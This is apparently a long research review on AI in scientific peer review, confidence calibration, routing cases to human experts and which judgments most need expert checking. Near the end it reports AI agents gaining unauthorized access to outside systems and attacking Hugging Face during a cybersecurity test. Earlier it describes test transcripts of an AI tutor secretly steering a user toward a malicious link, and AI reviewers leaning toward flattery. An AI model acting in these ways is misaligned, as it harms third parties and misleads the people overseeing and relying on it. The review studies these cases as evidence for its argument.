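Under the same limit on criticisms, the newer model in each family raised at most slightly more of the points human reviewers made than the older one did. Raising the limit helped much more. GPT-5.4 raised about twice as many criticisms when it could make up to fifteen, and precision did not fall. This suggests that GPT-5.2's high share of good criticisms in the main study didn't depend entirely on the limit of five.

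However, the precision scores look too high. Scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the AI judge approved 89%. The AI judge was scoring new reviews written for the benchmark, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The researchers say that, among other faults, the AI judges are too lenient toward technically detailed criticisms.

The researchers had checked that the AI judges agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. The best judge agreed with the scientists on correctness 88% of the time. But the scientists had rated about 88% of the main five reviewers' criticisms correct, so agreement is a poor test here, because a judge that approved everything would have done about as well.

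### Student projects in a narrow branch of statistics

In a smaller study, *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. The students used one specialized method, partially observed Markov process models, which estimate something hidden from imperfect measurements, such as the number of people infected with a disease from weekly case reports.

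About five other students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked their points and combined them into one review. Lee and colleagues ran four versions of an AI reviewer, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different instructions. On average, each version raised 32% to 36% of the points in a project's human review.

The AI reviewers were good at finding errors in code, even though the code used a specialized statistics package. One project's program ran without an error message but counted recoveries when it should have counted new infections. Another set the yearly cycle of stock prices to 365 days, although markets open on about 252 days a year. A reviewer has to understand the method to see why the first error matters, so the narrow subject did not prevent the AI from finding errors.

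All four versions missed the same 271 human points. Lee and colleagues used Claude to sort them into types.

| What the AI reviewers missed | Share |
|---|---|
| Weak arguments or unclear motivation | 29% |
| Misread statistical results | 28% |
| Poor figures and presentation | 22% |
| Ways to improve the model | 15% |
| Knowledge of the subject or data | 6% |

Connecting a technical result to what it means seems to be a larger problem for the AI reviewers than missing specialized knowledge. For instance, human reviewers recognized that a flat likelihood curve meant the data couldn't determine a parameter's value, while the AI reviewers took it for a failure of the fitting procedure. If missing specialized knowledge were the main problem, we would expect the last row to be much larger. The boundaries between types are loose, though, since a reviewer needs some knowledge of epidemics as well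 as statistics to suggest that repeated waves of an epidemic call for a more complex model.

The study also tested the effect of writing down a field's conventions. Researchers who use these models are supposed to compare them with a simpler statistical model. The AI reviewer with no special instructions never raised a missing comparison as a major problem in the 16 projects from the first semester. A version with a checklist and course notes raised it in about 13 of them. Some gaps in field knowledge are therefore easy to fill once an expert has written a checklist.

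The checklist did not clearly increase the overall share of human reviewers' points that the AI also raised. It mostly changed which problems the AI looked for, and the AI was better at finding coding errors without it. Lee and colleagues limited each review to 15 points, which may have forced this trade-off.

The version of the AI without special instructions raised six or seven major problems per project that no human had mentioned. Lee and colleagues call these findings plausible and checked some in case studies, but they did not measure what share were correct. Students are also a weaker comparison than journal referees, even with an instructor's corrections.

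### Errors, importance and novelty

A referee also has to decide whether a paper is new and important. In the Stanford HAI interview *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who runs experiments on AI in peer review, says AI is weaker at judging novelty and significance than at finding checkable inconsistencies, such as a number that differs between the text and a table. He adds that some of its judgments border on flattery.

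The largest trial of AI reviews supports him. For its 2026 meeting, the artificial intelligence conference AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one AI review and at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, surveyed authors and reviewers. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, but their most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. Shallow understanding of the research area was the fifth most common complaint.

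The main survey results combine all topics, so they don't show whether the reviews were less useful in niche areas. But the fifth complaint is evidence that shallow understanding can be a problem even in AI research, a field with plenty of published text for language models to learn from.

Biswas and colleagues also had a model insert weaknesses into published papers and tested whether AI reviews mentioned them. They compared reviews from the conference's system, which examined each paper in several stages, with reviews generated from a single request.

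| Inserted weakness | Found with one request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Technical correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Experiments and evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| The paper's overall story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

Significance comes last in both columns. The stage of the system that looked specifically at significance found 53% of the weaknesses in significance, but the final review left some of them out, so the problem was partly in choosing what to keep.

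An AI model also judged whether each review had found the weakness. A change that a model makes to the text may also be easier to spot than a real paper's lack of importance. Human referees do badly on such tests too. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which referees for a medical journal found, on average, only two of eight inserted weaknesses. The two tests used different papers and different errors, so their scores aren't comparable, but referees who miss that many weaknesses could gain a lot from help.

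The AAAI results seem to conflict with the *Nature* study, in which raters found AI criticisms more significant than human ones, because the two studies use "significance" for different things. The *Nature* raters judged whether a criticism mattered to the paper, while the AAAI respondents complained about AI's judgment of whether the paper mattered to the field. A referee may correctly see that a missing control undermines an experiment without knowing whether anybody needs the result.

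The AAAI respondents also said that AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more than human reviews did. Instructions may explain some of this difference. The *Nature* reviewers could pick at most five major problems, while the AAAI system wrote detailed lists of strengths and weaknesses. Respondents complained that its reviews were too long.

### Can AI agree with people about novelty?

Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) report an apparent exception in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*. They built a system for judging novelty and tested it on 182 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The system searches for related work, selects the 20 most relevant papers, extracts their methods and claims, compares these with the new paper's claimed contributions, and writes a short assessment. Its conclusions agreed with a human reviewer's 75.3% of the time, whereas two human reviewers agreed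 with each other 62.8% of the time.

This doesn't mean that the system judges novelty better than people do. Suppose that each paper is either novel or not, and that each reviewer independently gets it right with probability *q*. Two reviewers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If reviewers agree with each other 62.8% of the time, *q*, the chance that a reviewer is right, is about 75.3%. A perfect judge would agree with a reviewer that same 75.3% of the time. An assessor can therefore agree with reviewers more than they agree with each other by avoiding their individual mistakes.

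By this simple model, the system scored exactly as well as a perfect judge, which is suspiciously good for a system built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The exact match is a coincidence, because the real assessments were not simply yes or no, but there are other reasons to think the score is too high. GPT-4.1 wrote the system's assessments, summarized the human reviewers' scattered remarks about novelty, and then judged whether the two agreed. It may be more likely to find agreement when it wrote both. Afzal and colleagues had also used the same 182 papers to design the system's instructions.

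The disagreements fit Zou's remark about flattery. The system's conclusion was more favorable than the human one in 16.3% of comparisons and less favorable in 3.0%. Disagreements between two humans did not lean toward praise in this way.

To judge novelty, a referee must find out whether anyone has done the same thing before, then decide whether the difference from earlier work is large enough to matter. AI may be much better at the first task, which is largely a matter of searching, than at the second. A system like this one can help a referee with the search and leave the decision to her, which would make its conclusions easier to reconcile with the complaints at AAAI.

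AI's search for earlier work may be less reliable in specialized fields. Machine-learning papers are mostly free online and tend to share a vocabulary. In other fields, the closest earlier result may be in an old journal or use different terms, as happened with some of the Erdős problems. If the search misses that result, the AI may label the paper novel. A paper that is actually novel would also produce no close match, so the AI could not easily distinguish the two cases.

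### Helping referees write better reviews

Most of this evidence concerns AI that reviews papers alone. A randomized experiment at ICLR in 2025, covering about 20,000 reviews, instead tested AI that assists human reviewers. The AI gave reviewers feedback on their reviews and encouraged them to make vague comments more specific. For example, if a reviewer had called the experiments weak, it might ask which comparison was missing.

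According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, raters who didn't know which reviews had been revised found that the feedback improved the reviews of people who acted on it. Those reviewers may have been more conscientious than the rest, so comparing them with everyone else could exaggerate the benefit. Offering feedback at random avoids this problem only if the group offered feedback still includes the reviewers who ignored it.

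This kind of help may depend less on the AI's knowledge of the field. A model can detect a vague comment without being able to check whether it is correct, so its advice could be as useful for a paper on an obscure bacterium as for one on image recognition. For the same reason, it may miss an objection that is specific but mistaken. The revised reviews were also longer. Zou says the feedback increased reviewers' engagement, which is good for authors but probably means reviewers spent more time on each paper.

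## Whether reviewers can tell when the assistant is wrong

An assistant that does badly on some tasks causes little harm if someone can tell which tasks those are. Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each answer. A journal or safety team could then use *routing*, as DeepMind did in its fact-checking experiment, by accepting the AI's confident verdicts and sending the other cases to people. Experts would do frontier work without relying on the assistant, using the time they saved on routine cases, though routing wouldn't make AI any more helpful on the frontier work itself.

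An editor can use an assistant's confidence scores to choose which proofs to send to a referee only if the scores are informative. An assistant is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The editor also needs the assistant to have *discrimination*, meaning that its confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An assistant that gives the right verdict on 70% of proofs and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the editor choose because they are all the same.

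People must also do better than the AI on the cases they receive. Routing changes overall accuracy by the share of cases that people judge, multiplied by their lead over the AI on those cases. In the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, people judged 14.6% of the sentences. Their majority votes were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so routing added

$$0.146 \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

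Routing low-confidence cases to human reviewers should catch the problem if an assistant's confidence falls along with its performance on unfamiliar work. If its confidence stays high, the assistant will handle cases that should have gone to a reviewer.

### Confidence on hard and unfamiliar material

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from a law school entrance exam, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia.

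Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also wrote a set with only one type of question. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age, and the model predicts the age at death and estimates the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the correct probability. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

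Models trained to reason did much better. For every 10-point drop in the best achievable score, overconfidence rose by about 7 points in ordinary chat models and by less than 2 in reasoning models. This is encouraging for routing, but the difficulty here is easy to see, since a one-year margin is harder to hit than a twenty-year one. There may be no such sign of difficulty when a lemma in an obscure field is flawed.

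Evidence about rarity is less direct. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which models made more errors on less popular knowledge, but their confidence did not drop proportionally. According to the survey, users in specialized domains also often accept wrong answers that sound like an expert's.

If this is right, the same confidence threshold is less safe for rare topics than for common ones. Suppose an editor accepts any verdict with at least 80% confidence, and such verdicts are right 90% of the time on common topics but 70% of the time on rare ones. If she tested the threshold mostly on common topics, she would expect about one error in ten verdicts, but on rare topics she would get about three in ten.

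Training can improve or worsen calibration. Another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), reports that models are still usually overconfident and that reinforcement learning from human feedback may add to the problem. But *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training a small Meta model to report its confidence more accurately. On one set of questions, the model had more than 50% confidence in 84.8% of its wrong answers before training and in 13.3% afterwards. It was right on fewer than three in ten of these questions, so lower confidence in all its answers could explain much of the drop. It is also unclear whether calibration learned on one subject carries over to a rarer one.

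### Routing many kinds of question

The DeepMind experiment covered only fact-checking. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested routing on 1,586 questions from eight sources. The material included long stories, graduate-level science, puzzles, facts that take a web search to find, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving someone. More than 420 online participants and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the questions separately. The researchers used 634 questions to adjust the confidence scores and choose thresholds, then evaluated routing on the other 952.

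The AI answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and the participants' majority vote was correct on 49.9%. Routing raised accuracy to 69.3%, which is only about four more correct answers than the AI alone and could easily be due to chance.

| Who was right | Share of questions | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41.0% | 81% |
| Only the AI | 27.9% | 77% |
| Only the people | 8.9% | 65% |
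| Neither | 22.2% | 52% |

Perfect routing would have sent people all 85 questions that only they got right, adding 8.9 points. The best method sent them nine of those. As the table shows, the AI was least confident on questions that nobody got right. A low threshold therefore sends people many questions they can't answer either, and raising it adds questions the AI would have got right. Xu and colleagues calculated that even the best threshold chosen with hindsight would have added only 0.6 points.

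Confidence was least useful on the deception transcripts. A useful score should usually be higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. On a sample of 191 questions from all eight sources, the best score was higher for the right answer about 80% of the time. On the transcripts, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. Recalibration can turn a reported 90% into a more accurate 60%, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same scores.

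The transcripts made up less than a fifth of the test questions but a third of those that only people got right. In one set, people were better at noticing social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation toward a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats, such as suspicious links. Sorting cases by type might therefore work better than sorting them by the AI's confidence. A journal could likewise always send certain kinds of claim to a specialist, however confident the AI is, but someone would first have to find out which kinds the AI gets wrong.

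### Showing people the AI's two best answers

Xu and colleagues next looked for ways to help people with the questions the AI was least confident about. In one experiment, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The table shows the accuracy of individual participants on 122 test questions.

| Questions | Without the answers | With the answers |
|---|---|---|
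| AI right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All (122) | 28.4% | 38.3% |

Accuracy with the AI's answers shown was about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. The 5.3-point rise on the other questions could be due to chance. The AI counted as right if the answer it gave most often in 20 attempts was correct, so one of the two answers shown could be correct even when the AI counted as wrong.

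Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were not good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. But accuracy didn't fall on the questions the AI got wrong, probably because participants would have missed about four fifths of them anyway. An expert who gets most such questions right alone could lose much more accuracy by following wrong suggestions that often.

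The suggestions helped most when they were easy to check, such as when they pointed readers to the relevant part of a long story. They misled people on tedious questions, such as long nested logical expressions, where accepting the suggestion saved a lot of work. Participants also tended to settle on the first answer and overlook the second, even when the second was correct. Specialized review could produce the same temptation, because referees have more reason to accept an objection unchecked if checking it would take an hour rather than a minute.

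### Splitting a question into parts

In a second experiment, the AI split each question into about nine parts on average and answered them all. People had to answer only the parts where its confidence was below 80%. The AI then combined the answers into one. The table compares this method with majority votes of unaided participants and with the AI alone.

| Material | Questions | Unaided people | With parts | AI alone |
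|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that need a web search | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Deception transcripts | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |
| All | 122 | 35% | 30% | 38% |

The method suits questions made of separate facts. To find out who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born, someone can look up the year and then the election. People answered about half the parts of these questions. On the long stories they answered almost none, so the improvement came from the AI and only raised accuracy to what the AI achieved alone.

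On the deception transcripts, the AI strayed from the question participants were supposed to answer. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. Participants had to judge whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The AI split this into ten parts about topics such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, and none of them addressed that question.

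The AI got some of the science questions wrong for another reason. It was 90–100% confident in every part, so it sent none of them to people.

This method relies on the AI to identify what needs checking. That may be a serious weakness for an unprecedented paper, because the hardest part of reviewing it can be figuring out which step or assumption to doubt.

These results come from lay participants. Experts would probably have done much better on the science questions, so they could have corrected more of the AI's errors, while a stronger model would have left fewer to correct. The "unaided" participants could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. The questions came mostly from public benchmarks, so GPT-5-mini may have seen some of them in training.

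### Answering from one's own knowledge

The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed its transcripts and suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, without judging those answers.

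In the 399 attempts at exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when they sent no messages. This fits the simple strategy, but it is weak evidence because harder questions probably lead to longer conversations.

The pattern didn't appear in the timed reading task, where participants had too little time to read the whole story. Recchia and colleagues point out that the strategy would have helped little there. But the teams also beat the model by 10 points on that task, so the strategy probably doesn't explain all of their success.

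A little arithmetic shows how the strategy can beat the model without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, and the model is right with probability *m* on any question. The team's accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*, which exceeds the model's by

$$k(1-m)$$

If the person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right 70% of the time, the two together are right 79% of the time, 9 points more than the model alone. If the model improves to 95%, that advantage shrinks to 1.5 points.

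### Helping people check unfamiliar answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, and each had two possible answers. The model answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew it was usually, but not always, right.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the paper, describes the first experiment in full. Each of 192 people answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 (an older OpenAI model), and could then change their answers. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Overall accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%.

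People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but that difference could be due to chance. Those who read both did significantly better on the questions the model got wrong. They also moved less toward the model's answer overall, which suggests the arguments made them more skeptical in general. This skepticism helps when the model is wrong but can make people less accurate when it is right.

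The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers.

Final accuracy was 73% with this guidance and 74% without it. Participants each did about 16 hours of research, but on average they were no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4. The guidance was mediocre. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

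Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when they were wrong. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Someone who weighs the evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers, because at least some searches should turn up a problem, although it can be reasonable to trust an answer more after a search that finds nothing against it. The average increase therefore suggests that participants gave too much weight to the absence of contradictions or to anything that supported GPT-4's explanation. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes.

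### Showing evidence without a verdict

The DeepMind experiments suggest that people check better when the assistant shows them evidence without its verdict. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they became more accurate on sentences the AI had judged correctly but less accurate on those it had misjudged. When they saw only search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% unaided to 79.3% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, and it did not fall on those the AI had misjudged (64.0%, against 61.5% unaided).

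Jain and colleagues combined this form of assistance with routing and reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set of sentences. That was two points more than routing to unaided people and 3.6 points more than the AI alone. So a well-designed combination can beat an AI that is more accurate than the people helping it.

Practice may explain some of the last two points. The unaided ratings came from the first round, while the assisted ratings came from a later round open to earlier participants. When Jain and colleagues tested more practised raters, routing without assistance reached 90.3%. Showing these raters the evidence no longer made a clear difference to their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate.

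This approach suits fact-checking because a rater can quickly compare a quotation with the sentence. It could also work for specialized questions with written answers, such as the tax rule on barns. It is harder to use on a new proof, because the assistant can't quote an existing page to show whether the proof is correct. If the proof has a subtle gap, the assistant may have only an argument to offer, and in these experiments it was the AI's arguments that could mislead people.

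### Whether experts keep their advantage

The participants in these experiments were not specialists, and Recchia and colleagues note that confirmation bias may be weaker when evaluation is easier, for example because the judges are experts. The formula *k*(1 − *m*) also suggests that experts could gain a lot in niche fields. If a specialist knows 80% of the answers and the model is right half the time, together they are right 90% of the time, 40 points more than the model alone. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite. Teams of people and AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

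The advantage may not last. If the model's accuracy in the niche field rises to 95%, the specialist's contribution falls to 4 points. It could fall further if the model has learned most of what the specialist knows, because its remaining errors would then be in areas she doesn't know either. Knowledge that nobody has written down would keep its value longer.

Professional skill also doesn't guarantee that people can tell when to trust an AI. The consultants described earlier did worse with GPT-4 on a problem that looked no harder than the ones it handled well. But in the diagnosis trial, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone, so they must often have failed to get or accept its better answers. Neither group was working at the frontier of its field.

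Even a leading expert has less of an advantage on new work, because *k*, the share of answers she already knows, is lower. A specialist may see immediately that an assistant has misunderstood a standard technique or an unwritten convention. But if the assistant wrongly accepts a proof that rests on a new method, she may not notice the mistake without checking the proof herself.

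## Which judgments most need experts

According to Premise 3, the judgments that most need experts are unlike an assistant's training data. If this is false, an assistant's weakness on new proofs matters less, because experts might do more good by checking something else. Whether it is true depends partly on what "most need" means.

### Total harm and harm per expert hour

A kind of judgment could need experts most because checking all of it would prevent the most harm, or because each hour of checking would. Suppose an organization produces *N* outputs of some kind, a share *e* of them contain an error, each error does harm *H*, and an expert takes *t* hours to check one output. If she catches every error, checking all the outputs prevents harm of *N* × *e* × *H*. Each hour of her time prevents

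$$\frac{eH}{t}$$

The second expression does not include the number of outputs, so a very common kind of work can rank first on total harm but much lower on harm per hour. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that experts catch every error.

| | Routine outputs | Frontier outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 20% |
| Harm per error | 1 | 30 |
| Total harm prevented | 1,000 | 600 |
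| Hours per check | 0.05 | 5 |
| Total hours | 50,000 | 500 |
| Harm prevented per hour | 0.02 | 1.2 |

The routine outputs account for more harm in total, but an hour spent checking frontier outputs prevents sixty times as much harm as an hour spent checking routine ones. With only 500 expert hours, the organization could check every frontier output and prevent 600 units of harm, or check 10,000 routine outputs and prevent 10. Checking everything would take 50,500 hours.

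Total harm is a better guide to where an automated checker would be worth building, because running the checker on one more output takes few resources. Premise 3 is about experts, whose hours are scarce, so it seems more natural to read it in terms of harm prevented per hour.

Assuming that experts catch every error favors the premise, because they miss more errors in frontier work than in routine work. The assumption hardly matters in this example, since an hour of frontier review would do less good than an hour of perfect routine checking only if experts caught fewer than one in sixty frontier errors.

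The example also leaves out other safeguards. Let *b* be the probability that something else, such as an automated test or a customer's complaint, would catch an error before it did any harm. An expert hour then prevents only

$$\frac{eH(1-b)}{t}$$

If other safeguards would catch 90% of routine errors but only 20% of frontier ones, the harm left for experts to prevent falls to 100 on the routine outputs and 480 on the frontier ones. Frontier work then ranks first on both measures. The premise that frontier work most needs experts is therefore much stronger if other safeguards do miss frontier errors.

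### Errors that later research inherits

A payroll program that miscalculates wages will produce complaints on payday, but a false theorem may cause no trouble until another mathematician uses it, and by then several papers may depend on it.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 is a small example. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but that is not an error rate, because few people could have read many of the manuscripts by then.

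One expert working at the pace of First Proof's referees would need more than four working years to check all 722 manuscripts. Producing the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Work that uses AI is also becoming common. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Some of the rise may come from authors being more open about using AI, and those who used it may have checked its output carefully. Still, an error in an AI-written proof now has more ways to reach later papers than a year ago.

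The withdrawals also show limits to the case for the premise. Someone found the error within a day, so in at least this area of frontier research, the attention of mathematicians around the world was another safeguard. An obscure preprint would get much less attention.

A result can also be new without being important. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his specialty and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If nobody builds on the other 23, errors in them will do little harm, and checking them is a poor use of an expert's time. But it took an expert like Buzzard to identify the seven worth checking.

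The mistake was also an ordinary sign error, the kind that a patient reader or an automated checker can often find. But one of the withdrawn manuscripts is about "Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", and few people could say which sign is right there. A frontier paper can contain hundreds of judgments, many of them routine for anyone who can follow the text.

### AI-run research on unpublished questions

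Frontier work may also need experts because so few people can judge it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the best-qualified reviewers they could find, people who had already spent months on the same question. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

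For each question, an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to produce a paper. The original authors then graded it as if reviewing for the conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. They failed mainly in deciding what they could conclude from the experiments. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

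An AI reviewer made almost the same criticism, objecting that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that no advantage existed. In general, the AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts did, but mixed the most damaging ones with many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers when they should have reconsidered their methods.

So an editor with only the agents' final AI reviews would probably have correctly rejected both papers. That counts against the premise, since it suggests these verdicts didn't need an expert. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about both too. One of the outside AI tools had also recommended accepting early drafts. The experts' clearest contribution was identifying which faults mattered most.

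The study covers only two papers, partly because such grading takes days of a rare expert's time. The graders also knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, they found similar failures.

### Research that experiments can't settle

A more theoretical argument for the premise comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether people could evaluate such research if AI did it. Work that improves a number, such as a program's speed, is the easiest to evaluate. What he calls normal science is harder, but people have a fairly good record of evaluating it. Conceptual research is harder still, because people evaluate it mainly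 by thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak test.

Suppose an AI system writes an argument that a future model will stay honest once it is too capable for people to supervise. A reviewer can look for gaps in the reasoning, but she can't run the future model to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that developers can't safely put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to study substitutes, such as its honesty in tests. Someone then has to judge how much the substitute reveals about the danger.

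Bowkis and colleagues call such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Choosing which lines of research to pursue is another example. They warn that if AI agents take over more of this work, the results will contain undetected systematic errors, even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

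If they are right, errors in this work are costly and other safeguards are unlikely to catch them, which supports premise 3. But the flaw in human judgment also makes an hour of expert review less valuable. An expert who shares the AI's mistaken assumption may study its argument for a week without finding the error. So work can need better checking without needing more hours from the experts now available. A new experiment that turns part of the question into normal science might help more than those extra hours.

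In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, in the hope that it can then help automate the conceptual research. This would leave experts less to judge by thought alone, but only if the easier research is relevant to the harder questions.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objects that *Can we safely automate alignment research* underestimates how much normal science depends on conceptual progress. Before a biologist measures how quickly a drug works, for example, she has to decide what counts as working, and a precise measurement of the wrong thing won't help. If the reader is right, judgments that are hard to evaluate occur throughout science, including in fields with thousands of published experiments.

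The reply makes premise 3 harder to defend as it stands, because the premise is about work unlike the training data, and a conceptual question can be very familiar. Philosophers have written for more than two thousand years about whether the ends justify the means, so a language model's training data contains many arguments about it, but there is no agreed way to check the answer. Such a question may need an expert's judgment because it is hard to evaluate, even though it is neither new nor rare.

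### Ordinary checks left undone

Some serious failures don't involve hard judgments. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and it traced this to misconfigured evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do). Making sure that an evaluation's settings match its intended design is usually routine engineering work.

Every routine error in the earlier example does the same harm, which hides cases like this. Suppose an error in 1,000 of the million routine outputs would do harm of 500, and an error in any of the rest would do harm of about 0.5. The average harm per error is still 1, and the total is still about 1,000. But checking just those 1,000 outputs takes 50 hours and prevents harm of about 500 on average. That is 10 per hour, more than eight times what an hour spent on the frontier outputs prevents.

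An organization therefore can't rank its judgments by novelty alone. It first has to find the routine ones where a mistake would have very serious consequences. The settings that keep a test contained are an obvious candidate.

A defender of the premise can reply that such checks may not need experts. Once an organization knows which settings matter, it can list them, and a junior engineer or a simple program can check them before every test. The expert's work is to write the list, which may take frontier judgment when the model being tested is more capable than any before it, because a setting that was harmless with earlier models may be dangerous with the new one. After a failure, the missing check often looks more obvious than it did beforehand.

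A second case from July shows how hard it can be to tell which checks are ordinary. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the test had contributed to the misbehavior. The test's developers had not meant to set impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

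Anyone could put checking a test for impossible tasks on a list, but when the tasks involve attacking software, the check might take a security specialist hours for each one. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, notes that it isn't always easy to determine whether a weakness in a program allows an attack.

These cases suggest refining the premise rather than rejecting it. Experts can do the most good per hour where errors would do serious harm, other safeguards are weak and no simpler check is enough. Frontier work often meets these conditions, though not when nobody will use it, and some familiar work meets them too.

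### An unprecedented event with a very long record

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is a mixed case. The incident had no close precedent, but the problem with most of the material was its volume. The investigators had to get through more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, too little time to read all 1,300 transcripts. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even if the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years, for all of them.

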